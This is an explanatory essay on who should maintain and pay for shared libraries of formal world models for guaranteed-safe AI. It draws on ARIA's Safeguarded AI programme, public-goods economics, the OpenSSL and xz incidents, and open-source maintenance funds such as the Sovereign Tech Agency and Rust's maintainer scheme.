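# Who maintains and pays for shared libraries of formal models

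## What a library of formal models is and what looking after it involves

A formal library is a shared collection of definitions, models and proofs written in a language a computer can check. Mathematicians keep such libraries for theorems, and engineers keep them for software that must not fail. Once a library exists, anybody can build on it at almost no extra cost, but somebody still has to decide what goes in, repair it when the software it depends on changes, and respond to people who report mistakes. The body responsible for this work is the library's steward.

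Most existing formal libraries cover mathematics or computer programs, but a proposal in AI safety is to build checked models of parts of the physical and social world, such as power grids, batteries, epidemics and road traffic. Nobody has yet settled who would maintain these models or pay for them.

### The guaranteed-safe proposal

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argued in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that AI systems in dangerous settings should meet standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear plants. They thought testing alone could not show that a system meets such standards, because testers may miss a critical failure. They proposed a design with three components. A world model describes mathematically how a system and its surroundings behave. A safety specification states mathematically which effects on those surroundings are acceptable. A verifier then produces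 evidence, at its strongest a proof, that the AI system meets the specification, provided the world model is right.

The world model is needed because most of what people mean by safety concerns outcomes. An engineer can prove that a controller never requests more than 50 kilowatts by examining the controller alone. To prove that a hospital's lights stay on, the engineer also needs a description of the battery, the wiring and the demand. That description has to handle both Bayesian uncertainty, to which the modeller can attach probabilities, and Knightian uncertainty, for which the modeller can only give a range and the verifier must check everything inside it.

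A guarantee of this kind depends on the accuracy of the model behind it, and Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for how much model error weakens it. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each time step, and a proof covers n steps, then the probability that the system behaves safely is at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For the same thousand-step proof, this lower bound is 99.9% if ε is one in a million and about 37% if ε is one in a thousand.

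Sceptics object that the world is too complicated for any such model to be accurate enough. The paper replies that every approach to AI safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that in a world model they are at least written down. This is fair, but written assumptions help only if competent people read them and revise them when they stop being true. The paper's ranking of world models reflects this, since one of the higher levels requires that human experts in the field have fully audited the model.

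People or AI systems write proofs in a proof assistant, which is software such as Lean, Rocq, Isabelle or HOL that checks each step. A small part of the program, called the kernel, determines whether a proof is accepted. If the kernel is sound, mistakes made by the rest of the software or by the AI that wrote the proof cannot let a false theorem through. An error that does let one through is called a soundness bug. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a proof checker can be written by hand in a few hundred lines of code, though the kernels of the widely used assistants are larger. A kernel cannot check whether a definition labelled "battery" actually describes a battery.

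That judgement takes human time, which is the main reason for sharing models. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the founding thesis of a British funding programme, calls the models the "root of trust" for certification and concludes that teams of people must audit them. It would be wasteful for every team to audit its own battery model from scratch. The models also have to fit together, since a lockdown in an epidemic model changes the demand in a grid model, and different specialists will probably build the two. Engineers can make a large safety proof manageable by splitting it into reusable proofs about components. Dalrymple and colleagues add that developers must pay for thorough testing of each new AI system, but can reuse specifications and verification methods at a much lower marginal cost. This economic argument omits the cost of maintaining the specifications and methods.

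### A battery and its second user

An invented component shows what reuse involves. Let E be the usable energy in a battery in kilowatt-hours, p the power drawn in kilowatts, h the length of a time step in hours and η the discharge efficiency. At each step k,

$$E_{k+1} = E_k - \frac{h\,p_k}{\eta_k}, \qquad 0 \le p_k \le 50, \qquad 0.9 \le \eta_k \le 1.$$

The model attaches no probabilities to η. It allows any value in the range at every step, which makes this a case of Knightian uncertainty. The component's documentation states further assumptions: the cells are between 10 and 35 °C, the battery is less than eight years old, and self-discharge is negligible. With the equation comes a theorem. Each step removes at most 50h/0.9 kilowatt-hours, so after n steps

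$$E_n \ge E_0 - \frac{50\,n\,h}{0.9}.$$

The loss over one hour is at most 55.6 kilowatt-hours, so a hospital that starts with 100 keeps at least 44.4. This proves that it would meet a required reserve of 40 for that hour.

Now a second team wants the same component for a pumping station in the mountains. It has to trust the kernel, which is the easy part. It also has to trust that "usable energy" means what its own gauge measures and that h is in hours, because entering minutes may produce no error message. The 0.9 figure, which the proof assumes, came from somebody's measurements on some type of cell, and the team has to trust that too. At −15 °C the efficiency may fall below 0.9, and the theorem, though still true, no longer applies to this battery. A thermometer and a monitoring program could catch the problem while the station is running, and Dalrymple and colleagues recommend such checks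 together with a backup controller that takes over when the model fails.

Ammann points out in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, that a party that did not produce a proof needs good reason to believe the proof is about the system in question. For the station's regulator, that means knowing which version of the component the team used and whether anybody has corrected it since.

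### The steward's work

Suppose an engineer wants to add charging to the battery model. The engineer submits a pull request (a proposed change to the library), and a maintainer, who has the right to accept changes, reviews it. The proof assistant has already checked the proofs, but it cannot check whether the new definitions describe real charging, whether they duplicate something already in the library, or whether others will be able to use them. The maintainer spends their time on these questions.

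The library also needs maintenance when nobody has proposed a change to it. When the developers of the proof assistant release a new version, or the maintainers of a dependency rename a lemma, proofs that used to pass can fail even though the mathematics is the same. Somebody then has to repair them or keep the library on the old version, which works for a while but eventually makes it incompatible with everything that has been updated.

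Correcting errors is more delicate, because a correction can hurt people who relied on the mistake. If new measurements put the battery's minimum efficiency at 0.85, the worst loss over an hour rises to 58.8 kilowatt-hours, and the hospital is left with at least 41.2. The hospital's proof still holds, but only barely. A user who needed a reserve of 43 no longer has a valid guarantee, and only the steward can find and warn everyone affected.

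Maintainers also have to document the models' assumptions in words that an electrician can follow, and publish numbered releases so that a safety case can refer to a fixed version. Test machines recheck the library whenever someone proposes a change, and they need both money and an administrator. The steward also has to decide the library's scope, such as whether to include models of lead-acid cells or driver behaviour. Accepting a model means committing to maintain it, so a steward that cannot refuse contributions will eventually have more models than it can maintain.

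If a component costs B to build and k a year to maintain, its total cost after T years is B + kT, and upkeep exceeds the building cost after B/k years. If yearly upkeep is a tenth of the building cost, that takes ten years, which is not long for a model of a power station. The yearly cost is not fixed, because it grows with the size of the library, the number of projects that depend on it and the pace at which the underlying software changes. Research grants usually pay for construction. Users could pay for upkeep, but each has reason to leave it to the others.

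AI should make the mechanical part of upkeep cheaper. Agents that write proofs can also repair them, and the toolkit that Ammann describes would check additions incrementally, so a new fact would not require rechecking the entire database. But Ammann expects that, as verification scales up, trust will concentrate in specifications and assumptions, which people must still audit carefully. The remaining yearly cost will therefore be for expert work.

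### ARIA's unanswered question

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds ambitious research, will soon have to deal with all this. Its *Safeguarded AI* programme has £59m to build tools for modelling and verifying critical systems, according to the programme page. David Dalrymple, the first-named author of the guaranteed-safe paper, designed the programme and was its first director. The three parts of his plan were a common modelling language with its software, machine-learning research, and applications in fields such as electricity grids and clinical trials.

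ARIA has dropped the middle part of the programme, the machine learning. It had planned to award £18m for this work to a single non-profit, but stopped the selection in late 2025, shortly before applications closed. In an interview ARIA published, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that each frontier model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected, and that many of the abilities the money was meant to fund would now probably be developed without it. ARIA moved the £18m into tooling. Dalrymple has since become a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme since before it started, has replaced him as director.

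ARIA also changed the applications it funds. It dropped a planned second round for cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical processes, and turned to cybersecurity, where it is backing eight projects with £22m. For world-model libraries, this means more money for the platform that would hold the models and less for the models themselves. One first-round team, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built a library and mathematical models of the processes they described. ARIA is letting the first-round projects run to their scheduled end and has considered extending only a few. The founding thesis allowed such teams to treat their domain models and libraries as their own property, so the upkeep of this library may well depend on one company's plans.

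The tooling is open source by default. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025) call for proposals offered £14.2m to between three and six teams, for 27 months of work on the software backend and 30 months on the interfaces, starting in June 2025. Anyone may use the resulting code under either the MIT or the Apache 2 licence, both of which permit commercial use and modification but don't oblige anyone to repair the code. ARIA wants the code to be open because it hopes rival parties will use the tools as a platform to verify statements about each other's AI systems, and they would be unlikely to trust a platform that one of them owned.

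The programme is due to end in late 2027, and ARIA's list of *Safeguarded AI* theory projects already marks seven of 22 as closed. In the May 2026 thesis, Ammann lists "how to steward an open-source commons" among the matters still to work out, including maintenance, documentation, standards, governance and a community of contributors. The thesis also has a research strand called "Stewardship", but that concerns how institutions can keep the technology accountable. Funders of earlier programmes for verified software reached the same point, since those programmes also had fixed terms.

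ARIA's programme and funding pages still named no steward in late November and early December 2026. The open call on the *Safeguarded AI* funding page funds teams to build verified security software in eight-week cycles and promises support towards adoption, but it lists no money for upkeep. In an earlier call, ARIA did give weight to whether applicants could get their results widely used, for instance by "upstreaming", which means handing code to the maintainers of an existing project. That can work for a repair to an established program, but a new library of world models has no existing project to join.

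A few components already have maintainers. Ink & Switch, a research group in the programme, maintains Automerge, an engine that keeps separate copies of the same data in sync. In its project description, *Collaboration infrastructure for safeguarding AI*, the group says the programme will probably miss some of its goals, but it expects to deliver useful open-source building blocks even if the full vision fails. Such components can outlive the programme because somebody was maintaining them before it began, but the common modelling language and any library written in it had no earlier maintainer.

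Six kinds of body could take the job, and the one that does the work need not be the one that pays:

- An academic consortium would fit upkeep around its members' research, as the groups behind Rocq, Isabelle and HOL have done for decades.
- A standards body would gather the firms that use the models, much as the Modelica Association does for models of physical components.
- A public agency would put the work on a government budget, as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) does with reference data.
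- The funder, here ARIA, could keep paying after its programme ends.
- A foundation would collect gifts or membership fees and use them to pay maintainers, an approach that the seL4 Foundation takes with a verified operating-system core.
- A company would sell licences or support and maintain the library out of the income, as AbsInt does with the verified compiler CompCert.

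## Why users pay too little for a library they all need

An open formal library is close to what economists call a public good. One person can use it without leaving less for others, and nobody can easily keep non-payers out. A second hospital that downloads the battery model takes nothing away from the first. Neither has to pay, so each has a reason to free-ride, using the library and leaving its cost to others. The economist Paul Samuelson gave the theory its mathematical form in 1954. A year later he gave the examples of an outdoor circus and national defence, in a passage that the campaign group KEI reprints in *Social Goods*.

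### Twenty firms and a fifth of a reviewer

Samuelson also worked out how much of a public good a society should buy. With a loaf of bread the answer is easy: a baker should bake one more if the person who eats it values it at more than it costs. Everyone benefits from the same extra unit of a public good, so the right comparison is between its cost and the sum of what all the users would give for it:

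$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} MB_i(Q) = MC(Q).$$

Here $MB_i$ is the value to user i of a little more of the good, and MC is the cost of providing it. James Buchanan, another American economist, pointed out in *Pure and Impure Public Goods*, a chapter on the Econlib site, that the rule also covers bread. Nobody else values your loaf, so all the other terms in the sum are zero.

Suppose that 20 firms use a library, and that its steward buys Q reviewer-years of work each year at c = £100,000 apiece. Each firm values this at a·ln(1+Q), with a = £120,000. The logarithm makes every extra reviewer worth less than the one before. A little more reviewing is worth a/(1+Q) to a single firm, which will pay for it only while that exceeds the cost, so voluntary payment stops at

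$$\frac{a}{1+Q} = c \quad\Rightarrow\quad Q = \frac{a}{c} - 1 = 0.2.$$

Once somebody has paid for this fifth of a reviewer, about ten weeks' work, no firm wants to buy any more. Samuelson's condition adds up the benefits of all 20:

$$\frac{20a}{1+Q} = c \quad\Rightarrow\quad Q = \frac{20a}{c} - 1 = 23.$$

After costs, the firms together gain about £418,000 a year from the fifth of a reviewer and £5.3m from the 23 reviewers. If they split the cost of the 23 equally, each would pay £115,000 and still end up about £245,000 better off than with the fifth of a reviewer. But any one firm would do better still by not paying while the other 19 do. The steward could then afford 1.15 fewer reviewers, which would cost that firm about £5,900 in lost value and save it £115,000.

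Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, argued that this happens wherever a large group has a common interest, even if its members all agree on what they want and how to get it. The problem gets worse as the group grows. With 40 firms, the joint optimum in the example rises to 47 reviewers, but firms acting voluntarily still pay for only 0.2. Olson describes a case like this in a footnote, where a large group still pays for a little of a collective good. He thought it rare in practice, because the first unit usually costs more than it is worth to any single member. The example fits his view if nobody will take a contract shorter than six months. A firm would then have to spend £50,000 on reviewing worth £48,700 to it, so the library would get none.

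### Changing the assumptions

The figure of 23 is only illustrative, because it depends on the logarithm, under which the twentieth reviewer is still quite useful. If each firm instead valued reviewing at a(1 − e^(−Q)), which levels off much sooner, the joint optimum would be 3.2 reviewers and firms would voluntarily pay for only 0.18. The shortfall is still large, but its size depends on how quickly extra reviewing stops helping.

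The example also assumes that the firms are alike. If one of them is instead a large user that values the library ten times as highly, at a = £1.2m, it will pay for 11 reviewers by itself. The other 19 firms will pay nothing, because a further reviewer is worth only about £10,000 to each of them. The joint optimum is now almost 34 reviewers, so the library has about a third of what it should have, which is still far better than before. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small, though he regretted the word's moral overtones. He called a group "privileged" if at least one member would gain by paying the whole bill. In other groups, members may manage to cooperate if they would notice when one of them stopped paying. Otherwise, Olson expected the group to provide nothing without coercion or a separate reward for those who contribute.

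A further assumption is that non-payers get the full benefit. If a steward can exclude them, the library becomes a club good, and membership fees can pay for it. Buchanan developed his 1965 theory of clubs using examples such as shared hotel bathrooms and swimming pools. Each new member of a pool reduces what the others pay but also makes it more crowded, so the club has a best size, somewhere between one family and the whole town. When charging for every swim would be too much trouble, the club can rely on annual dues or season tickets, as Buchanan notes in *How should Common-Access Facilities be Financed?*

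An annual fee of £115,000 would keep all 20 firms, since each gets about £381,000 of value from the library, but it would exclude a university laboratory that values reviewing at a sixth of what a firm does. The laboratory would get £64,000 of value and could use the library at almost no cost to anybody, so excluding it would waste that value. Fees would also defeat one purpose of a world-model library, which is to let outsiders check a safety claim for themselves. In any case, ARIA has already given away the code for the tools it funds through its licences. A steward whose code is free can still charge for scarce benefits that are separate rewards in Olson's sense, such as a quick review, early warning of an error or a vote on what the library should cover.

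Firms could also sign pledges that bind them only if the others sign. If the agreement requires all 20 signatures, a firm that refuses ends the scheme and loses about £245,000 a year, so it should sign. Olson saw two difficulties. If the organisers settle for 18 signatures, any firm that expects 18 others to sign will stay out. If they insist on all 20, any firm can hold out for a discount, and all 20 can work out that the rest would probably give in, because covering the holdout's entire share would raise each of their payments only from £115,000 to about £121,000.

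A smaller group may do better. Five of the firms acting together would fund five reviewers at £100,000 each, and each of the five firms would gain a net £115,000. The other 15 would each get £215,000 of value without paying. The five may resent this, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* explains, withdrawing to punish the others would hurt the five as well.

Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied how people manage shared resources, noted that Olson's argument came to be known as the "zero contribution thesis". Taken literally, the thesis is wrong, because many people will pay their share if they think others are paying too. In laboratory games where people can keep some money or put it into a common pot, they typically put in about half at first, and less in later rounds once they see others holding back. Ostrom also found fishing grounds and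 irrigation systems that local users had kept going for generations by making their own rules, checking on one another and starting with mild penalties. Those users mostly knew each other and expected to stay, which put them under pressure to cooperate that a procurement department doesn't face. Her findings therefore probably apply better to the people who maintain a library than to the companies that use it.

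### Reviewers' time runs out

Ostrom's work also matters because a library's reviewers have limited time. Any number of people can copy the library, but an hour spent reviewing one contribution is unavailable for others. In this respect the library is more like a fishery, where fish caught by one boat are unavailable to the rest.

Suppose a steward has one reviewer, who works 1,600 hours a year. Repairs take 600 hours, which leaves 1,000 for new contributions. If 100 pull requests arrive, each can get ten hours of review. If 200 arrive, the reviewer can give each one five hours, leave 100 until next year, or skip some of the repairs. The person who sends the 101st pull request gets whatever benefit it brings, but the burden falls mostly on other contributors and on users who depend on the repairs. Contributed code can therefore leave a library worse off, especially one whose value depends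 on someone having carefully checked the definitions.

The remedy, which would be familiar to the communities that Ostrom studied, is to link what people take out to what they put in. A library might ask everyone who submits a change to review somebody else's. This works only if contributors are competent to review, and few newcomers are. GitHub's *What to expect for open source in 2026* (2026) describes a gap between the number of participants in open-source projects and the number of maintainers who feel responsible for them. GitHub expects the gap to widen as new developers arrive at record rates. Contributions written by AI add to the changes awaiting review.

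### OpenSSL and xz

Open-source software has the same economics, and it is old enough to show what underpayment does. OpenSSL is a library that much of the web uses to encrypt connections. In April 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a bug in OpenSSL that let anyone on the internet read up to 64 kilobytes of a server's memory at a time, sometimes including passwords or secret keys. The programmer had left out a check on the length of a message. The faulty code had been in released versions for two years.

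Steve Marquess, who managed the project's money, wrote a few days later that OpenSSL usually received about $2,000 a year in donations. Consulting contracts paid most of the bills. The project had one full-time developer, and Marquess thought it needed at least half a dozen. In the week after the disclosure, about 200 people donated a total of about $9,000. Large technology companies later pooled money through the Linux Foundation, an industry body, which arranged to pay two full-time developers.

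The OpenSSL case fits the worked example rather well. Companies that would have lost millions without OpenSSL each left the others to pay for it, and they began to pay once a crisis and an organiser had brought them together. It is less clear that money would have prevented the bug, because an OpenSSL developer reviewed the faulty change and missed the error, and another reviewer might have missed it too.

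In the xz case, an attacker gained access by exploiting the shortage of maintainers. The xz tools compress files on most Linux systems, and for years one volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained them. In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending useful patches. Other accounts, probably controlled by the same people, complained on the mailing list that Collin was too slow and should hand the project over. Collin replied in June 2022 that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and that xz was an unpaid hobby project. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer. In early 2024 two releases contained a hidden backdoor that would have let the attacker run commands on affected servers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it that March because logins on his test machine were taking half a second too long. By then the backdoor had reached test versions of several Linux systems,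 but hardly any of the stable versions that most servers run.

Whoever was behind Jia Tan gained control of a piece of infrastructure by doing two years of unpaid work on it when nobody else was offering to. In a formal library, the kernel would reject such an attacker's false proofs, but the attacker could still use a maintainer's rights to add a subtly wrong definition of "usable energy".

### What the surveys of maintainers show

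Collin's situation is common. Tidelift, a company that paid maintainers on behalf of corporate customers, surveyed maintainers in 2024. Help Net Security's *Paid open-source maintainers spend more time on security* reports that 60% described themselves as unpaid hobbyists, the same share as the year before. Of all respondents, 44% were hobbyists who would have liked some pay and 16% were hobbyists who did not want any. For 24%, maintenance was part of a salaried job. Sonar's *Maintainer burnout is real* reports that in Tidelift's 2023 survey, 22% had given up a project and 36% had thought about it. Their reasons included loss of interest (51%), burnout (44%) and too little pay (38%).

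More recent publications report similar findings but add less new evidence than their dates suggest. OpenUK's *Open Source Skills Report 2026* (2026) puts both the share of unpaid maintainers and the share who have considered leaving at around 60%. Both figures are so close to Tidelift's that they may well come from there. *Open Source Developers Are Exhausted, Unpaid, and Ready to Walk Away*, published by It's FOSS, describes research by Miranda Heath, a psychologist at the University of Edinburgh, into why maintainers burn out. Heath reviewed the academic literature, analysed 57 texts from open-source communities and interviewed seven developers. This is enough to identify causes of burnout but not to measure how common it is. The software company Sentry paid for the research as part of a campaign to get firms to fund maintainers.

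These figures count against the strict version of Olson's argument, since most maintainers give something away. Some enjoy the work and others hope it will help their careers. But almost four in five of Tidelift's unpaid hobbyists spend ten hours a week or less on maintenance, while 82% of those who earned most of their income from it spend more than 20. Pay may not be the only reason for the difference, because people who already do a lot of maintenance are also more likely to find someone to pay them. Still, when a battery model needs three weeks of a specialist's work, there may be no specialist with even ten free hours a week to do it.

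### What all this software is worth

The best-known attempt to value open-source software is *The Value of Open Source Software* (2024), by Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou. They used two data sets, one covering the open-source code in companies' products and the other the code that runs on companies' websites, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. From the number of lines in each package, they estimated what programmers would charge to rewrite it. Rewriting all the widely used packages once would cost $4.15bn. They then multiplied the cost of each package by the number of firms using it and got $8.8tn, the bill if every firm had to write its own copy. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) notes in *The Economic Value of Open Source Software Contributions* that this second figure ranges from $2.6tn to $13.2tn, depending on the assumptions.

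The larger number has a serious weakness. If open-source software vanished, somebody would write an encryption library and sell it, so firms would not each write their own. Whitacre (2024), in *Questioning “The Value of Open Source Software”*, pointed out that the economists had tried assuming this in an appendix and got only $177m, about one fifty-thousandth of the headline figure. Whitacre, who worked for Sentry at the time, would have made the appendix the main result. But $177m is also hard to believe, because it is less than a twentieth of what writing the software once would cost, and a seller who earned that much would make an enormous loss. The true value probably lies somewhere between the two figures.

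Counting lines also misses most of a steward's work. *A Toolkit for Measuring the Impacts of Public Funding on Open Source* (2024) lists maintenance and non-technical labour among the things such estimates leave out. The estimates would be even less accurate for a formal library, because a good maintainer often replaces a long proof with a short one, and correcting 0.9 to 0.85 in the battery model adds no lines.

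Even a perfect estimate of a library's total value would not show how many reviewers to hire. Samuelson's condition depends on how much one more reviewer would add, which can be very little even if the library is worth trillions. Unrepaired bugs and tired maintainers are therefore better evidence of underpayment than the $8.8tn estimate.

### Why companies pay for some of it

Plenty of shared software is funded. The Linux Foundation has roughly 1,500 member companies, and competing firms pay engineers to work together on the Linux kernel. Boysel and Lawson (2026), in *ROI for Open Source Software Contribution*, surveyed 567 organisations for the foundation and found that 72% contributed in some way. Those that could give figures for their returns reported getting back an average of $3.60 for every dollar they spent on contributing code, $2.40 for direct financial support and $4.80 for foundation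 membership. These figures deserve some suspicion because respondents estimated their own returns, only between 118 and 165 of them answered those questions, and the foundation that published the results depends on membership fees.

The reasons respondents gave are more convincing than the ratios. A firm that needs a change in a shared program can offer it to the project or keep a private version, and 45% of the organisations had private versions. Somebody has to update these whenever the original changes. The average organisation had 86 of them, which took 60 hours each per release, or 5,160 hours (about $258,000) in total. Handing the change to the project passes much of that work to others. Contributors also reported benefits that free riders don't get, including faster answers to security problems, at least two months' notice of important changes and some influence over what the project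 does next.

In the worked example, a private benefit of this kind works like a discount. If each reviewer-year a firm pays for brings it £50,000 in benefits that no other firm shares, the effective cost falls to £50,000. The number of reviewers paid for voluntarily then rises from 0.2 to 1.4, so the library has somebody working on it. The joint optimum also rises, to 47, so the firms still pay for far too few.

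Organisations with more than 5,000 employees spent 11,152 hours per release on their private versions, compared with 147 for those with fewer than 250, so the largest users have the most to gain from contributing. In separate work on GitHub projects, Boysel found that free riding was widespread and that dominant contributors crowded out outsiders, as happens when one large firm pays for 11 reviewers and the other 19 stop paying. Whether developers contributed at all depended heavily on whether their peers did, which is closer to Ostrom's account.

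Firms may also want free riders. *Open Sourcing as a Profit-Maximizing Strategy for Downstream Firms* sets out a model in which customers jointly develop a design that they would otherwise have to buy. If they give it away, the commercial supplier loses other buyers too. Grid operators who are tired of paying for a vendor's battery model could fund an open one for this reason, and they would not mind that the hospital never pays.

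Most of these motives apply mainly to software that firms want to change. Once the battery model does what a grid operator needs, the operator has no patch to contribute and little to gain from influencing the next release, but somebody still has to recheck the efficiency figure when the battery cells change. Boysel and Lawson found the widest gaps between use and contribution in the software that organisations depend on most, including operating systems, databases and programming languages.

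## What grants for software maintenance have achieved

Since 2014, technology companies, charities and governments have set up programmes to pay for some of the maintenance that users of open-source software leave undone. The sums are small, and few people have checked what the money achieved.

### From OpenSSL to research software

The companies that helped OpenSSL after Heartbleed did so through the Core Infrastructure Initiative, which the Linux Foundation set up in 2014. Just over a dozen firms each pledged $100,000 a year for three years. In 2020 the Open Source Security Foundation, also part of the Linux Foundation, replaced it. The new body concentrates on security, which is only part of a steward's work. For example, its Alpha-Omega project has paid for a security developer at the Python Software Foundation.

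Research software has its own funders. The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the philanthropy of Priscilla Chan and Mark Zuckerberg, began its Essential Open Source Software for Science grants in 2019. The first round offered grants of $50,000 to $250,000 for one year, and later rounds offered up to $400,000 over two years. *Evaluation of software impact designed for biomedical research* (2023) lists these grants and an award scheme at the US National Cancer Institute among the few sources of money for maintaining research software, and concludes that the need is much greater than the money available. Britain has since set up the Research Software Maintenance Fund, which the Software Sustainability Institute runs with £4.8m of public money.

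The US National Science Foundation's POSE programme (Pathways to Enable Open-Source Ecosystems), which began in 2022, offers up to $300,000 for a year of planning and up to $1.5m over two years for building an organisation to run an open-source project. It does not pay for work on the software itself. A world-model library might need this kind of grant first, since it has no steward yet.

### What Germany buys

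The best documented of these programmes is the Sovereign Tech Fund, which the German economics ministry finances. Its *Evaluation Report Pilot Phase* (2023) describes a trial in which nine projects each received about €200,000 for six months' work. The fund's budget was €11.5m in 2023 and €17m in 2024. In late 2024 it expanded into the Sovereign Tech Agency, which runs several programmes. A parliamentary committee approved about €19m for the agency for 2025 (heise online, *Budget 2025*). Parliament then failed to pass the budget before an election, and the agency warned applicants on its page *Applications Open* that decisions might take several months longer than usual.

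Contracts now start at €50,000 and run for 6 to 24 months. They have no upper limit, though Interoperable Europe, a European Commission site, puts the largest at about €1m. The agency pays as the work reaches agreed milestones. Around the time the fund became an agency, it had received 500 applications totalling €114m and had made €23.5m available, according to heise online's *More than funding*.

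To qualify, a technology must already be widely used in other software and need important work that nobody else is paying for. The agency does not fund prototypes. OpenSSL would have easily met these conditions in 2014. A new library of world models, however good it was, would probably fail the first condition until many projects depended on it. By then it might have gone several years without proper upkeep.

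The agency has also found it hard to pay for upkeep without paying for new features, and it tells applicants that development is its primary focus. On 2 December, *Sovereign Tech Agency commissions additional 464,160 € of FreeBSD Improvements for Enterprise* (Dickison, 2026) announced a four-month contract for work on FreeBSD, an open-source operating system. The nine work packages include better tools for reviewing changes, but most add features that FreeBSD lacks or has only in part, such as full support for secure boot and networking for containers. The aim is to attract business users. The new features may be worth the money, but they will leave FreeBSD's maintainers with more code to look after.

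The agency's fellowship comes closer to paying for maintenance itself, because it supports a person rather than a list of tasks. It had six maintainers in 2025 and has 14 fellows in 2026, including technical writers and community managers. The agency is also piloting a version of the fund for the European Union. Its *EU Sovereign Tech Fund Survey*, open until the end of November 2026, asked developers which technologies mattered and what threatened those technologies.

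### Rust's maintainers in residence

Beránek (2026) explains in *What is maintenance, anyway?* why task lists fit maintenance badly. Nobody knows what will break next, so a maintainer cannot promise a particular result by a particular date. Even after successful work, a maintainer may have nothing to report except that things still work as they used to. Beránek was helping to design a fund for the maintainers of Rust, a programming language, that would pay for people's time instead.

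The fund raised its first $350,000 from Google, Amazon Web Services, OpenAI and the Rust project's Leadership Council. According to *Funding team progress update* (Matsakis, 2026), a full-time "maintainer in residence" gets $10,000 a month, wherever they live, and a half-time one gets $5,000. Contracts last a year, and the team expects to renew them but does not guarantee it. Many of the 45 people who asked for support would have preferred a full-time job, which the team cannot yet offer because it has no assured income.

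In August 2026 the Rust Foundation's *Congratulations to the First Round of Rust Project Maintainers in Residence* named one full-time resident, three half-time residents and two grant recipients. The foundation has since added a resident for Cargo, Rust's package manager. At the published rates the first four residents cost $300,000 a year, which leaves $50,000 of the original money for everything else. The funding team would also like to give people a final payment of perhaps three months' pay if it cannot renew their contracts, which would cost $30,000 for the full-time resident alone.

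The team decides which parts of Rust need help before it considers individuals. It favours reviewing changes, sorting bug reports and other work with no obvious corporate sponsor. Google and Amazon are paying for this work anyway, which counts a little against Olson's argument. The foundation's account suggests they pay because employees who work on Rust argued for the money inside each company.

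In November 2025 the team surveyed active Rust maintainers. About 35% had some funding for their Rust work, including people who got only a token sum each month, and a similar share had never had any. Respondents spent about 40 hours a month on Rust on average. That average includes paid maintainers, so it overstates volunteers' hours if paid maintainers work longer. At the fund's rates, 40 hours a month would cost about $2,300, so $350,000 would pay about a dozen people to work those hours for a year.

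In *what open source maintainers shared with us*, the Sovereign Tech Agency reports similar answers from 536 maintainers in 2024. One in three received nothing for their work, and another 30% earned too little from it to live on. The agency was asking about a planned fellowship, so people who needed money were probably more likely to reply.

### Outputs and effects

Rust's scheme is too new to have results. Older programmes have many outputs to report. In *I'm delighted to rejoin the Sovereign Tech Fellowship*, hugovk, one of the German fellows, lists 55 releases and 1,401 merged pull requests for 2025. But hugovk manages releases of Python, which appear on a yearly schedule, and most of them would have come out without a fellowship. hugovk also calls the figures "arbitrary statistics". The post's description of release days is more useful. When somebody's new code failed its tests at the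 last minute, hugovk had time to wait for a fix, whereas some other release managers had removed similar changes.

The Sovereign Tech Fund's evaluation of its pilot is based on interviews with six of the nine projects. Most had used the money to bring forward urgent work that they would otherwise have fitted in around paid contracts. One had set up an emergency rota covering every time zone. No project could charge its usual commercial rate, and some accepted 30% less. The interviewers worked independently of the team that awarded the money, but the interviewees had just received €200,000 and might have wanted more, so they had reason to judge the pilot favourably. The interviewers did not speak to any projects that had gone without funding.

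Measuring a grant's effect requires an estimate of what would have happened without the money. In *Measuring the Invisible*, Domenech Burin (2026) tried to do this for 12 code repositories belonging to four of the fund's projects: the Python Package Index, RubyGems, the Fortran tools and the data-transfer program curl. Domenech Burin compared them with 62 unfunded repositories, matched mainly on popularity and on how much other software depends on them. The study extracted common patterns from the unfunded repositories' activity, found the mix that best reproduced each funded repository's history up to its contract, and projected that mix forward. The estimated effect is the difference between what happened and the projection.

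| Activity per quarter | Estimated change | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| New issues (bug reports and requests) | +249% | 0.0001 |
| Merged changes | +175% | 0.04 |
| Commits (individual edits to the code) | +144% | 0.006 |
| New proposed changes | +138% | 0.04 |
| Closed issues | +127% | 0.16 |
| Contributors | +3% | 0.93 |
| Releases | −48% | 0.06 |

The p-value is the chance of getting an estimate at least this far from zero if the money had made no difference. Domenech Burin concludes that the funding got existing contributors to do more but did not bring in new ones. The increase in new issues may mean users became more engaged, or that issues were arriving faster than anyone could resolve them.

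The first part of that conclusion is easy to believe, since paying developers to write code should produce more code. The sizes of the effects are much less certain, and Domenech Burin treats them only as a sign of direction. The calculation averages logarithms, so a jump from two commits to eight in a quiet repository counts about as much as one from 200 to 800 in a busy one. With seven measures, some low p-values can occur by chance, and only commits and new issues would remain statistically significant under a stricter threshold of 0.05 divided by seven. The results for closed issues and releases are too noisy to establish an effect, but they don't rule out large ones, including a halving of releases.

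There are other reasons for caution. Domenech Burin works for the agency and chose these four of the 187 projects in its portfolio partly because they were among the oldest. Projects that the agency shortlisted but could not afford would have made a better comparison group, but they had not consented to the use of their data. The fund also looked for developers who were ready to start on a backlog, and such projects might have become busier without funding. The paper also reports 54 quarters of history before funding, but its records begin in 2015, which would put the contracts in 2028.

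The more serious gap for a steward is that the paper gives no figure for how long the extra activity lasted after the funding ended. Each estimate is an average over the quarters after a contract was signed. Domenech Burin also did not measure security or whether individual maintainers stayed. The table does not cover the quality of a library's definitions either, so they could get worse even if the library scored well on every row.

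Evaluations like this one are rare partly because they also cost money. *Evaluation of software impact designed for biomedical research* reports a survey of developers in the National Cancer Institute's programme, in which 68% said lack of time was a major barrier to evaluating their software's impact and 57% said lack of funding was.

### The cost of applying

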